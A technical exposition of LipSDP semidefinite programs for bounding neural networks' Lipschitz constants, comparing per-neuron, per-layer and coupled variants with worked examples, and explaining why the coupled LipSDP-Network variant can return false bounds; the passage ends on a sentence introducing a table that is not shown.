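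If the input changes by 2 and every neuron's output changes by 1, the network's output does not change, and zᵀMz = 2(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃) − 4ρ. This is at most zero only if ρ ≥ 9/8. Setting λ₁ = λ₂ = λ₃ = 3/4 attains 9/8, because the quadratic form of −M is then ½(s − 3a/2)², where a is the input change and s is the sum of the neurons' output changes. The best LipSDP bound is therefore √(9/8) ≈ 1.06, about 6 per cent too large. The naive product bound is about 2.12.

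In general, we should expect the bound to be somewhat loose, because a semidefinite program that always returned the exact constant would efficiently solve a problem that Scaman and Virmaux proved NP-hard.

### Several hidden layers

For a deeper network, the vector of differences contains the change at every layer: z = (δ₀, δ₁, …, δₗ), where δₖ is the change in the outputs of hidden layer k. Three fixed matrices extract what the proof needs from this vector. For two hidden layers they are

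A = (W₀ 0 0; 0 W₁ 0),  B = (0 I 0; 0 0 I),  C = (0 0 W₂).

The product Az is the list of changes in the inputs of all hidden neurons, layer after layer. Bz is the list of changes in their outputs, and Cz is the change in the network's output. With E₀ = (I 0 0), which picks out δ₀, the matrix for any number of layers is

M(ρ, T) = (A; B)ᵀ (−2αβT  (α + β)T; (α + β)T  −2T) (A; B) + CᵀC − ρE₀ᵀE₀,

where (A; B) means A placed on top of B. The diagonal matrix T now has one entry for every hidden neuron in the network.

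The proof is the same as before. Multiplying M by zᵀ on the left and z on the right gives the weighted sum over all neurons, plus ‖f(y) − f(x)‖², minus ρ‖y − x‖². The weighted sum is nonnegative, so M ⪯ 0 implies that √ρ is a Lipschitz bound. This is Theorem 2 of the 2019 paper, again restricted to diagonal T.

For two hidden layers with slopes in [0, 1], let T₁ and T₂ be the parts of T that belong to each layer. Multiplying out gives this block matrix:

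| | δ₀ | δ₁ | δ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **δ₀** | −ρI | W₀ᵀT₁ | 0 |
| **δ₁** | T₁W₀ | −2T₁ | W₁ᵀT₂ |
| **δ₂** | 0 | T₂W₁ | −2T₂ + W₂ᵀW₂ |

The matrix is block-tridiagonal, meaning that only the diagonal blocks and their immediate neighbours can be nonzero, because the activations of layer k relate δₖ₋₁ to δₖ and involve no other layer. Each additional hidden layer adds a row and column of blocks with the same pattern. If α is not zero, each diagonal block except the last gains a term −2αβWₖᵀTₖ₊₁Wₖ, but the zero blocks stay zero. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses this pattern to split the condition into smaller ones without changing the bound. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (2024) derives equivalent conditions layer by layer.

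M has one row for each input and each hidden neuron, so a network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons each gives a matrix with 984 rows. The number of outputs doesn't affect the size of M, because the output weights enter only through W₂ᵀW₂.

Passing the output of the small network through one more ReLU gives a two-layer example:

g(x) = ReLU(ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x − 1)).

The weights are W₀ = (2, 1), W₁ = (1, −1) and W₂ = 1. With multipliers 1 and 2 in the first hidden layer, 1 in the second, and ρ = 4, the matrix −M is

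| | a | b | c | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 4 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| **b** | −2 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| **c** | −2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| **e** | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Here e is the change in the additional neuron's output. The quadratic form is (2a − b − c)² + 2c² + (b − c − e)², so the bound is again 2. The bound is exact because the small network's output is never negative, so the additional ReLU leaves it unchanged.

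### Why the program always has a solution

For slopes in [0, 1], the naive product bound is itself a feasible point. Give every neuron in hidden layer k the same multiplier, τₖ = ‖Wₖ‖² ⋯ ‖Wₗ‖², the product of the squared norms of all later weight matrices. For any two vectors u and v, 2vᵀ(u − v) ≤ ‖u‖² − ‖v‖², so the weighted inequality of layer k contributes at most

τₖ(‖Wₖ₋₁‖²‖δₖ₋₁‖² − ‖δₖ‖²)

to zᵀMz. When the contributions of all layers are added to the output term, which is at most ‖Wₗ‖²‖δₗ‖², everything cancels except

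(‖W₀‖² ⋯ ‖Wₗ‖² − ρ)‖δ₀‖².

This is zero when √ρ is the product of the norms, so the optimal LipSDP bound is never larger than the naive product bound. For the small network, the recipe gives T = diag(2, 2) and ρ = 10. The matrix inequality also holds with the same T and ρ = 5.5, which lowers the bound from 3.16 to 2.35.

*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) also concludes that the one-layer program always has a feasible point, but the multiplier it proposes, ½‖W₁‖² for every neuron, is too small. For the single neuron f(x) = ReLU(x), this multiplier gives M = (−ρ ½; ½ 0), whose determinant is −1/4, so M has a positive eigenvalue for every ρ. Doubling the multiplier fixes the argument.

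### What the solver optimises

The unknowns are ρ and the diagonal entries of T, which makes 201 numbers for the network with 200 hidden neurons. The program is

minimise ρ subject to M(ρ, T) ⪯ 0 and λᵢ ≥ 0 for every neuron i.

Because the weights are known constants, each entry of M is a constant plus a linear expression in ρ and the λᵢ. M(ρ, T) ⪯ 0 is therefore a linear matrix inequality, and the program is a semidefinite program. The set of feasible pairs is convex. In the small network, for example, T = diag(1, 2) with ρ = 4 and T = diag(2, 2) with ρ = 5.5 both satisfy the inequality, so their average, T = diag(1.5, 2) with ρ = 4.75, must satisfy it too. The Schur complement confirms this by showing that this T allows any ρ of at least 4.6.

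Minimising ρ instead of the bound L = √ρ keeps the problem a semidefinite program, because M is linear in ρ but not in L. The problem would also stop being convex if the weights were unknowns alongside T, because M contains products such as TW₀. Pauli and colleagues wanted to adjust the weights during training, so they held T fixed and rewrote the condition for α = 0 to make it linear in the weights.

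The biases do not appear in M, so a certificate remains valid if the biases change but the weights do not. The matrices A and B come from *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019), where the biases do remain. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas wanted to prove that a network's outputs stay in a safe region when its inputs come from a given set. That depends on the values themselves, so they added a constant entry 1 to the stacked vector and extended the matrix with a row and column containing the biases.

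Papers use different symbols and scalings for the same program, which matters when comparing multipliers or copying a formula. Pauli and colleagues write L² for ρ, and *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses γ, with √γ as the bound. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) uses L for the square of the bound. It also divides the whole matrix by L, which puts −I in the first block and 1/L in the last, and maximises 1/L. Its multipliers are therefore those of T divided by ρ. Its networks end with an activation layer, so the identity replaces the final weight matrix.

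### Assembling the program

1. **Inputs.** Collect the weight matrices W₀, …, Wₗ and a correct slope interval [α, β] for the activation. The biases are not needed.
2. **Assembly.** Build A from W₀, …, Wₗ₋₁, placing each matrix in its own block row. Build B from identity matrices shifted one block to the right, and C from zeros followed by Wₗ. Create one unknown λᵢ per hidden neuron, put these on the diagonal of T, and form M(ρ, T) from the general formula.
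3. **Constraints.** Require M(ρ, T) ⪯ 0 and λᵢ ≥ 0. When α = 0, the matrix inequality already forces the multipliers to be nonnegative, because a symmetric matrix with no positive eigenvalue has no positive entry on its diagonal. Stating the constraint anyway protects against mistakes for other intervals.
4. **Objective.** Minimise ρ.
5. **Output.** Return √ρ. For the two-layer example g, a correct program returns 2 up to the solver's accuracy, and a result near 4 means that the square root is missing.

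## Choosing one multiplier per neuron or one per layer

The proof that √ρ is a Lipschitz bound works for every diagonal T with nonnegative entries, so the user can choose how many of those entries the solver sets independently. Fewer independent entries make the program smaller, but the bound stays the same or gets larger.

### The two variants

LipSDP-Neuron gives each hidden neuron its own multiplier, so T = diag(λ₁, …, λₙ), where n is the total number of hidden neurons. LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier for all the neurons in a hidden layer, so T is block-diagonal with blocks λ₁I, …, λₗI, where l is the number of hidden layers. Counting ρ, LipSDP-Neuron has n + 1 unknowns and LipSDP-Layer has l + 1. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, these counts are 201 and 3. Fazlyab and colleagues proposed both variants in 2019, along with LipSDP-Network, which adds multipliers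 for pairs of neurons and can return invalid bounds.

The matrix M(ρ, T) has 984 rows for this network whether each neuron or each layer has its own multiplier. LipSDP-Layer therefore saves less work than its smaller number of unknowns suggests, although it was faster in every timing that Fazlyab and colleagues published.

Any other way of sharing multipliers among neurons also gives a valid bound. For example, one multiplier for every group of ten neurons gives a bound between the per-neuron and per-layer bounds.

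### The order of the bounds

For activations with slopes in [0, 1],

true Lipschitz constant ≤ LipSDP-Neuron ≤ LipSDP-Layer ≤ naive product bound.

The first inequality is the soundness theorem. The second holds because LipSDP-Neuron minimises ρ over a set that includes every T LipSDP-Layer allows.

The third follows from the feasible point that gives the naive product bound. That point uses the same multiplier, λₖ = ‖Wₖ‖² ⋯ ‖Wₗ‖², for every neuron in hidden layer k, so it is also feasible for LipSDP-Layer.

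The proof that this point is feasible drops the terms λₖ‖Wₖ₋₁δₖ₋₁ − δₖ‖², and LipSDP-Layer can usually use them to lower ρ. It cannot when some δ₀ makes all the dropped terms zero. Every neuron then passes on its input change in full, and each weight matrix stretches the change it receives as much as it can, so ‖Wₗ ⋯ W₀‖ equals the product of the norms. In every other case LipSDP-Layer gives a strictly smaller bound than the naive one. Neither variant can go below ‖Wₗ ⋯ W₀‖, because if we choose δₖ = Wₖ₋₁δₖ₋₁ for every layer, the activation terms vanish and M ⪯ 0 requires ρ ≥ ‖Wₗ ⋯ W₀‖².

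### What a shared multiplier gives up

Suppose the inputs of a layer's neurons change by the vector u and their outputs by δ. With slopes in [0, 1], each δᵢ lies between 0 and uᵢ, so δ lies in a box with opposite corners at 0 and u. A shared multiplier keeps only the sum of the neurons' inequalities, δᵀ(u − δ) ≥ 0, which describes the ball whose diameter is the segment from 0 to u. This ball passes through every corner of the box and extends beyond its faces. Unequal multipliers turn the ball into an ellipsoid through the same corners, and LipSDP-Neuron can adjust the lengths of its axes. The naive product bound uses a larger ball, centred at 0 with radius ‖u‖.

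Raising the input of the network f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x − 1) by 1 changes the inputs to its two neurons by u = (2, 1). The network's output then changes by b − c, where b and c are the changes in the two neurons' outputs.

- In the box, b − c is at most 2.
- In the ball with centre (1, ½) and radius √5/2, it is at most ½ + √10/2 ≈ 2.08.
- In the ball around 0 with radius √5, it is at most √10 ≈ 3.16.

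The last two numbers are the LipSDP-Layer bound and the naive product bound. With one hidden layer, LipSDP-Layer has a single quadratic inequality. The S-procedure is exact in that case, so LipSDP-Layer returns the largest value over the ball.

The ball also limits how much LipSDP-Layer can improve on the naive product bound. From its centre u/2 we can move a distance ‖u‖/2 in the direction that the next weight matrix W stretches most, or in the opposite direction. At least one of these moves gives a δ with ‖Wδ‖ ≥ ½‖W‖‖u‖. Repeating the choice in every layer produces a vector z for which all the layer inequalities hold and the output change is at least the naive bound divided by 2ˡ. LipSDP-Layer therefore can't return less than this, which is a quarter of the naive bound for two hidden layers. The limit can matter for deep networks. Under the random-direction assumptions of Scaman and Virmaux,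 the naive bound for a network with four activation layers is about a hundred times too large, and LipSDP-Layer could reduce it by a factor of at most 16.

### A formula for one input and one output

When a network has a single hidden layer, one input and one output, we can solve both programs by hand. Let wᵢ be the weight into neuron i and vᵢ the weight out of it, and define

A = Σ|vᵢwᵢ| and B = |Σvᵢwᵢ|.

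For slopes in [0, 1], LipSDP-Neuron returns (A + B)/2. We can assume that no weight is zero, because a neuron with a zero weight does not affect how the output changes and can be deleted.

1. **Schur complement.** Changing the sign of M gives the block matrix (ρ  −wᵀT; −Tw  2T − vvᵀ). When 2T − vvᵀ is positive definite, this matrix is positive semidefinite exactly if ρ ≥ wᵀT(2T − vvᵀ)⁻¹Tw.
2. **Rank-one inverse.** Write q = Σvᵢ²/(2λᵢ). The matrix 2T − vvᵀ is positive definite exactly when q < 1. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which inverts a matrix after a rank-one change, gives (2T − vvᵀ)⁻¹ = ½T⁻¹ + T⁻¹vvᵀT⁻¹/(4(1 − q)). Substituting this, the condition becomes

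   ρ ≥ ½Σλᵢwᵢ² + B²/(4(1 − q)).

3. **Cauchy–Schwarz.** A² ≤ (Σλᵢwᵢ²)(Σvᵢ²/λᵢ) = 2qΣλᵢwᵢ², so the first term is at least A²/(4q). The same inequality, applied to the numbers q and 1 − q, gives A²/q + B²/(1 − q) ≥ (A + B)². Hence ρ ≥ (A + B)²/4.
4. **Equality.** The multipliers λᵢ = ½(A + B)|vᵢ|/|wᵢ| turn both inequalities into equalities. (If B = 0 they give q = 1, and the matrix inequality still holds as a limit of cases with q < 1.)

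In the small network the products vᵢwᵢ are 2 and −1, so A = 3, B = 1 and the bound is 2, which is the true Lipschitz constant. The formula for the multipliers gives 1 and 2, the same T used earlier to prove this bound by hand.

(A + B)/2 equals either the sum of the positive products vᵢwᵢ or the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones, whichever is larger. This is the network's formal Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope the weights allow if each neuron's slope can be anything between 0 and 1, independently of the input and the biases. LipSDP-Neuron always attains it in this class of networks. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) discusses the case φ(μx) − φ(νx) with μ > ν > 0 and gives μ as the best bound that follows from the monotonicity of φ. The formula gives the same bound, ((μ + ν) + (μ − ν))/2 = μ.

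For LipSDP-Layer, put the same λ everywhere. Then q = ‖v‖²/(2λ), and the first term in step 2 becomes exactly N²/(4q), where N = ‖v‖‖w‖ is the naive product bound. Minimising over q as in step 3 gives

(N + B)/2, with λ = ‖v‖²(N + B)/(2N).

LipSDP-Layer returns the average of the naive upper and lower bounds. In the small network, the average is (√10 + 1)/2 ≈ 2.08 and the multiplier is 1 + √0.1 ≈ 1.32. The two variants differ by (N − A)/2, which is zero exactly when the ratio |vᵢ|/|wᵢ| is the same for every neuron.

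The same average can be computed without a semidefinite program. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) describes loop transformation, which lies between the naive bound and LipSDP. It splits each activation into a linear part and a remainder with a smaller Lipschitz constant. For ReLU, the linear part is z/2 and the remainder is |z|/2, which has Lipschitz constant ½. The triangle inequality then gives the bound ½‖W₁W₀‖ + ½‖W₁‖‖W₀‖ for a network with one hidden layer. For one input and one output, this equals (N + B)/2. With more inputs and outputs, LipSDP-Layer's bound can be lower than this one but is never higher.

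### When the variants differ

A ReLU neuron gives the same output if its input weights and bias are divided by a positive number r and its output weight is multiplied by r. The small network can therefore also be written as

f(x) = ReLU(2x) − 100 ReLU(0.01x − 0.01).

The products vᵢwᵢ are still 2 and −1, so LipSDP-Neuron still returns 2. But N rises to about 200. LipSDP-Layer returns about 100.5 because it must use one multiplier for both neurons, and the best multipliers are now 1 and 20,000.

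*Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (Yin and Lesage-Landry, 2026) shows how the multipliers adjust to such a change for one hidden layer and a scalar output. If R is the diagonal matrix of the factors r, then T becomes RTR and the bound ρ stays the same. The same argument works for any number of layers and any slope interval, because rescaling the neurons multiplies M on both sides by an invertible diagonal matrix, which cannot create a positive eigenvalue. Kuang and colleagues make the general point that rescaling leaves LipSDP-Neuron's answer unchanged but can change LipSDP-Layer's.

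We can also choose the rescaling factors so that every multiplier becomes 1. LipSDP-Neuron's bound is therefore the lowest that LipSDP-Layer can reach or approach by rescaling the hidden neurons.

Neurons can be badly scaled without a contrived rewriting of the network. With ReLU between W₀ = (a 0; 0 1) and W₁ = (1 0; 0 a), for a > 1, one neuron has a large incoming weight and the other a large outgoing weight. The true constant is a, and LipSDP-Neuron finds it with multipliers 1 and a². With a shared multiplier λ, the two neurons require ρ ≥ a²λ²/(2λ − 1) and ρ ≥ λ²/(2λ − a²). The smallest ρ that satisfies both occurs where the right-hand sides are equal, at λ = (a² + 1)/2, and gives the bound √ρ = (a² + 1)/2. For a = 3, this bound is 5. As a grows, the LipSDP-Layer bound stays close to half the naive bound a², and its ratio to the LipSDP-Neuron bound grows without limit.

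At the other extreme, Kuang and colleagues construct a network with an even number d of neurons, input weights of 1, and output weights that alternate between −1 and 1. Every ratio |vᵢ|/|wᵢ| is 1, so both variants return d/2, half the naive bound of d. The true constant is d/2 for some biases and 0 for others, and no choice of T can remove this uncertainty.

| ReLU network | True constant | Neuron | Layer | Naive |
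|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x − 1) | 2 | 2 | 2.08 | 3.16 |
| The same function with its second neuron rescaled by 100 | 2 | 2 | 100.5 | 200.0 |
| W₀ = (3 0; 0 1), W₁ = (1 0; 0 3), no biases | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Ten neurons with weights 1 and ±1 | 0 to 5, depending on the biases | 5 | 5 | 10 |

### Measured differences

The code that Fazlyab and colleagues released includes a sample network with two inputs, hidden layers of 10, 30 and 20 neurons, and two outputs. Its weights are random numbers between 0 and 1, divided by 2. LipSDP-Layer, which uses 3 multipliers, gives a bound of 39.839 for this network, 9 per cent higher than the 36.482 from LipSDP-Neuron, which uses 60.

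In this example the whole 9 per cent comes from sharing multipliers, because LipSDP-Neuron is exact for networks whose weights are all positive. Let G = W₃W₂W₁W₀ and let x be the unit vector that G stretches most, which has only positive entries. Let uᵢ be the output of neuron i when x passes through the network with every slope equal to 1, and let pᵢ be the rate at which half the squared length of the network's output rises with uᵢ. Set λᵢ = pᵢ/uᵢ and ρ = ‖G‖². Then −M has no positive entries off its diagonal, and it maps the positive vector made of x and all the uᵢ to zero. Any symmetric matrix with these two properties is positive semidefinite, so ‖G‖ is a valid bound. No smaller bound is feasible, and a ReLU network without biases attains ‖G‖, because a positive input activates every neuron.

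The multiplier pᵢ/uᵢ measures how strongly the output depends on a neuron relative to how strongly the neuron responds to the input. It generalises the ratio |vᵢ|/|wᵢ|. In the sample network this ratio should vary most in the first and last hidden layers, where the average for each neuron is over only two incoming or two outgoing weights.

Trained networks are harder to judge, as the newer measurements come from related methods instead of the two variants themselves. Kuang and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and computed three upper bounds:

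- The naive product bound was 26.78.
- The naive product bound after they rescaled the neurons to make it as small as possible was 21.94.
- ECLipsE, a method by Xu and Sivaranjani that optimises one multiplier per neuron but handles the layers one at a time, gave 17.88.

Rescaling alone closed 54 per cent of the gap between the product bound without rescaling and ECLipsE's bound, in about a tenth of ECLipsE's time. Kuang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the advantage of semidefinite programming comes from finding the right scale for each neuron. They did not run LipSDP, whose per-neuron bound is never looser than ECLipsE's, so the true share may be smaller, though probably not by much, since Wang and colleagues describe ECLipsE's bounds as nearly as tight as LipSDP's. Kuang and colleagues also report that the gap between rescaled product bounds and the semidefinite methods almost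 disappears for networks trained with an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight, but they give no figures for this.

*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* compares explicit formulas for the multipliers that need no solver. On four MNIST networks with 100 to 400 neurons per layer, the formula with one multiplier per layer gave bounds of 17.40, 19.29, 18.75 and 19.04. The best formula with one multiplier per neuron gave 17.32, 19.04, 18.44 and 18.92, less than 2 per cent lower each time. On a random network with 100 layers of 100 neurons, the corresponding bounds were 74.57 and 67.64. Another per-neuron formula gave 91.33 on that network, worse than the shared multiplier, so extra multipliers help only if they are chosen well. Because none of these formulas minimises ρ, the numbers are upper limits on what each variant would return, and they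 give only a rough idea of how much the variants differ.

### Which variant to use

LipSDP-Neuron is the sensible default whenever the solver can handle it. Its bound is never worse than LipSDP-Layer's and does not depend on how the neurons are scaled, and the matrix inequality is the same size in both variants.

LipSDP-Layer is worth trying when memory or time is limited, or when a rough bound is enough. If the naive bound divided by 2ˡ is too large for the required guarantee, LipSDP-Layer cannot provide that guarantee. If LipSDP-Layer gives a small enough bound, there is no need to run LipSDP-Neuron, because both bounds are sound.

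It helps to rescale the hidden neurons before running LipSDP-Layer. A simple method is to make the norm of each neuron's incoming weights equal the norm of its outgoing weights. In a network with one hidden layer, one input and one output, the two variants then give the same bound. In deeper networks, rescaling one layer means the norms in the next no longer match, so the adjustment has to be repeated. Kuang and colleagues instead used a general-purpose optimiser on the logarithms of all the scaling factors to minimise the product of the spectral norms. By the ordering proved above, LipSDP-Layer would give a bound of at most 21.94 on their rescaled MNIST network.

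Rescaling also works for activations such as tanh, even though the rescaled weights define a different function, because LipSDP-Neuron gives the same bound for both sets of weights. Any LipSDP-Layer bound for the rescaled weights is at least as large, so it is also valid for the original network.

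## The variant that couples neurons and why its bounds are false

LipSDP-Neuron constrains each neuron separately. Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed LipSDP-Network, which adds inequalities between pairs of neurons in the hope of a smaller bound. These inequalities are false for every activation function whose graph isn't a straight line, so LipSDP-Network can return a number below the true Lipschitz constant, and for some networks it returns zero.

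### The 2019 claim

Every hidden neuron of the network applies the same activation φ, and a diagonal T makes no use of this. The proof for diagonal T would work just as well if each neuron had a different activation with slopes in [α, β]. To exploit the repetition, Fazlyab and colleagues enlarged the set of admissible matrices in their Lemma 1 to

T = Σᵢ λᵢᵢ eᵢeᵢᵀ + Σ_{i<j} λᵢⱼ (eᵢ − eⱼ)(eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ, with every λ ≥ 0,

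where eᵢ is the vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. The terms with eᵢeᵢᵀ form the diagonal matrix of LipSDP-Neuron, and each term with eᵢ − eⱼ couples neurons i and j. For a network with two hidden neurons, the only coupling is the matrix (1 −1; −1 1). In general, the enlarged set contains exactly the symmetric matrices that have no positive entry off the diagonal and no row with a negative sum.

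Putting T = (eᵢ − eⱼ)(eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ into the quadratic inequality for slopes in [0, 1] gives

2(Δφᵢ − Δφⱼ)((Δᵢ − Δⱼ) − (Δφᵢ − Δφⱼ)) ≥ 0.

This is the single-neuron inequality with Δᵢ − Δⱼ in place of Δ and Δφᵢ − Δφⱼ in place of Δφ. It means that if neuron i's input rises by 1 more than neuron j's, then neuron i's output rises by between 0 and 1 more than neuron j's.

With all couplings included, LipSDP-Network has n(n + 1)/2 multipliers for a network with n hidden neurons, or 20,100 for 200 neurons. Because it can set all the λᵢⱼ to zero, its optimal value is never above that of LipSDP-Neuron. Fazlyab and colleagues therefore called it the most accurate of their variants and the least scalable. They tried it on a random network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, coupling randomly chosen pairs, and found that the computation time grew quadratically with the number of coupled neurons. They concluded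 that the method was too slow for even modestly large networks, but did not question whether its bounds were valid.

### The error in the proof

The proof starts from a correct lemma about values rather than changes. Suppose φ(0) = 0, and let x₁, …, xₙ be the inputs of the neurons. The points (xᵢ, φ(xᵢ)) and (xⱼ, φ(xⱼ)) both lie on the graph of φ, so the slope between them lies between α and β. This gives one inequality for each pair of neurons. The origin also lies on the graph, and comparing each point with it gives one inequality for each neuron. Adding these inequalities with nonnegative weights proves the matrix inequality for every T in the enlarged set, with x and φ(x) in place of the changes Δ and Δφ. A very similar lemma appears in earlier work on safety verification by Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas. That work concerns a network's values at a single input, so the flaw in the Lipschitz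 proof does not affect it.

A Lipschitz bound needs the inequality for changes. To get it, Fazlyab and colleagues move the origin of each neuron's curve to the point where that neuron starts. If neuron i starts at xᵢ, its shifted curve is

φ̃ᵢ(δ) = φ(xᵢ + δ) − φ(xᵢ).

The proof then applies the lemma about values to the shifted curves. That lemma requires all neurons to have the same function, but two neurons that start at different points generally have different shifted curves. The points for neurons i and j then lie on different graphs, so the line between them need not be a chord of φ.

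The example network f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x − 1) shows the failure when x moves from 0 to 1. The first neuron's input starts at 0, so its shifted curve is max(0, δ). The second neuron's input starts at −1, so its shifted curve is max(0, δ − 1). The first neuron's input changes by 2 and its output by 2, which gives the point (2, 2) on its curve. The second neuron's input changes by 1 and its output by 0, which gives the point (1, 0) on its curve. The line between these points has slope 2, although no chord of ReLU is steeper than 1.

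The single-neuron inequalities still hold because each relates a point to the origin of its own curve. In the example, the slopes from the origin are 1 and 0, and both are allowed.

Lemma 1 is false for every nonlinear activation. If two neurons receive the same input change δ, then Δᵢ − Δⱼ = 0, and the coupled inequality reduces to −2(Δφᵢ − Δφⱼ)² ≥ 0, which holds only if the two outputs change by the same amount. For this to be true wherever the neurons start, φ(x + δ) − φ(x) would have to be the same for every x, so φ would have to be a straight line.

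Adding diagonal weight does not make the inequality hold for ReLU. If one neuron stays active while the other stays inactive, both single-neuron terms are zero, however large their multipliers are. The coupled term is −2λᵢⱼδ², so the sum is negative for any positive λᵢⱼ.

### A false certificate for the example network

For f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x − 1), the coupling T = (1 −1; −1 1) gives TW₀ = (1, −1) and

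−2T + W₁ᵀW₁ = (−2 2; 2 −2) + (1 −1; −1 1) = (−1 1; 1 −1).

With a for the change in the input and b and c for the changes in the neurons' outputs, the quadratic form of −M is

(a − b + c)² + (ρ − 1)a².

It is never negative if ρ ≥ 1, so M ⪯ 0 holds with ρ = 1 and the program returns the bound √1 = 1. The true constant is 2, since f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 2.

The matrix inequality itself is correct, and a solver would report success. The mistake is in the meaning of one term. Written out as an identity, the certificate is

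a² − (b − c)² = 2(b − c)(a − (b − c)) + (a − b + c)².

For the inputs 0 and 1, the changes are a = 1, b = 2 and c = 0. The left-hand side is 1 − 4 = −3. On the right-hand side, the square is 1 and the coupled term is 2 · 2 · (1 − 2) = −4. The coupled term is negative here, but the proof of the Lipschitz bound needs it to be nonnegative.

The network ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x + 1) has the same weights as the earlier example but different biases, and its Lipschitz constant is 1. M contains no biases, so LipSDP-Network returns 1 for both networks. That bound is correct for this network but too low for the earlier one.

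The same reasoning applies to ReLU networks of any size, because we can choose the biases to make each hidden neuron active or inactive near the input 0. Some choice of biases therefore makes the true Lipschitz constant equal to the formal one, the largest gain that the weights allow when the neurons' slopes vary independently between 0 and 1. A method that ignores the biases is sound for ReLU only if it never returns less than the formal constant. For networks with one hidden layer, one input and one output, LipSDP-Neuron already returns this constant. If coupling neurons lowers the bound for such a network, the new bound is false for some choice of biases.

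The value 1 is also the naive lower bound |W₁W₀| of the example. Like the diagonal variants, LipSDP-Network can never go below the norm of the product of the weights, because the activation terms also vanish for a coupled T when every neuron passes on its input change in full. For one hidden layer, LipSDP-Network reaches this norm whenever the matrix W₁ᵀW₁ belongs to the enlarged set. With T = W₁ᵀW₁, and with a and b now standing for the vectors of input changes and neuron output changes, the quadratic form of −M is

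‖W₁(b − W₀a)‖² + ρ‖a‖² − ‖W₁W₀a‖²,

which is never negative for ρ = ‖W₁W₀‖².

This casts doubt on an apparent sign of great accuracy in the 2019 paper, where Fazlyab and colleagues reported that the bounds with all couplings almost coincided with the naive lower bound in their experiments. The naive lower bound is the gain of the network when every activation has slope 1, and only straight-line activations satisfy the coupled inequalities for all inputs. The couplings can push the program towards treating the network as if it were linear, and we would then expect a result close to the naive lower bound whether or not the true constant is near it.

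### The published counterexample

Pauli and colleagues published the refutation in 2020, in the paper in which they used LipSDP for training. Their network has one input, two tanh neurons and one output, with

W₀ = (−1, −1) as a column, b₀ = (−1, 1), W₁ = (−1, 1) as a row, b₁ = −0.5.

Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), it computes

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5.

Pauli and colleagues chose the network f because it approximates the cosine between −π/2 and π/2, with a maximum error of 0.0843. The cosine has slopes of ±1 at the ends of this interval, so they estimated the network's Lipschitz constant as about 1. Differentiating f gives about 0.93, which its slope reaches in absolute value near x = ±1.06.

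The two neurons have the same input weight, so their inputs always change by the same amount. With T = (1 −1; −1 1), the product TW₀ is zero and −2T + W₁ᵀW₁ = −T. The matrix M then splits into two blocks, −ρ and −T, neither of which has a positive eigenvalue for any ρ ≥ 0, so the program returns 0. This would mean f is constant. LipSDP-Neuron returns 1, about 7 per cent above the true constant.

The coupled inequality fails when x moves from 0 to 1. The first neuron's input goes from −1 to −2, and its output changes by about −0.20. The second neuron's input goes from 1 to 0, and its output changes by about −0.76. Because both inputs change by −1, the coupled inequality requires the two output changes to be equal. They differ by 0.56, and f falls by that amount. The coupled expression is −2 · 0.56², or about −0.63, but Lemma 1 requires it to be nonnegative. The output changes differ because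 the neurons' biases place them on different parts of the tanh curve.

Pauli and colleagues also refuted Lemma 1 directly, without a network. They took two ReLU neurons whose inputs are (0, 1) at one point and (−1.5, 0) at the other, with the same coupling. The inputs differ by (1.5, 1) and the outputs by (0, 1), so the expression is

2 · (0 − 1) · ((1.5 − 1) − (0 − 1)) = 2 · (−1) · 1.5 = −3.

The paper gives −2 for this value, which is the contribution of the block −2T alone. This slip doesn't affect the argument, because both numbers are negative.

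### How large the error can be and when it stays hidden

The program returns 0 for the tanh example, whose true constant is 0.93, and it can also return 0 for larger networks, however large their true constants are. One such network has ten ReLU neurons, input weights of 1, and output weights that alternate between −1 and 1. A change in the network's input changes every neuron's input by the same amount, and the output weights add up to zero. If T couples each neuron to the next one, with equal and large enough multipliers, then TW₀ = 0 and −2T + W₁ᵀW₁ has no positive eigenvalue. The program therefore returns 0 for all biases, although the true constant is 5 for some of them. Adding more neurons of the same kind can raise the true constant without limit, and the program still returns 0.

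Removing the biases does not solve the problem either. Consider

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + 0.1x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − 0.1x₂).

The output weights are 1 and −1, so W₁ᵀW₁ is the coupling matrix and LipSDP-Network returns ‖W₁W₀‖ = 0.2 as its bound. But at the point (0, 1) only the first neuron is active, so f has gradient (1, 0.1), with norm about 1.005. Moving from (0, 1) to (0.05, 1) raises f from 0.1 to 0.15, a slope of 1.

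For this network, 0.2 is a valid bound when one of the two inputs being compared is zero. The network has no biases, so a zero input makes every neuron's input 0. All neurons then start from the same point, the shifted curves are the same function, and the proof is valid. The program therefore shows that ‖f(x)‖ ≤ 0.2‖x‖ for every x. A Lipschitz bound must also cover pairs of nonzero inputs, and the coupled program gives no guarantee for them.

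A test on one network can easily miss the error. On the page for their code, Fazlyab and colleagues run LipSDP-Network on their sample network and get 36.482, the same bound that LipSDP-Neuron gives. The two variants have to agree here because all the network's weights are positive. For such networks, LipSDP-Neuron already returns the norm of the product of the weight matrices, and LipSDP-Network can't go below that norm, so no network of this kind can reveal the error.

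The table compares the two variants on these networks.

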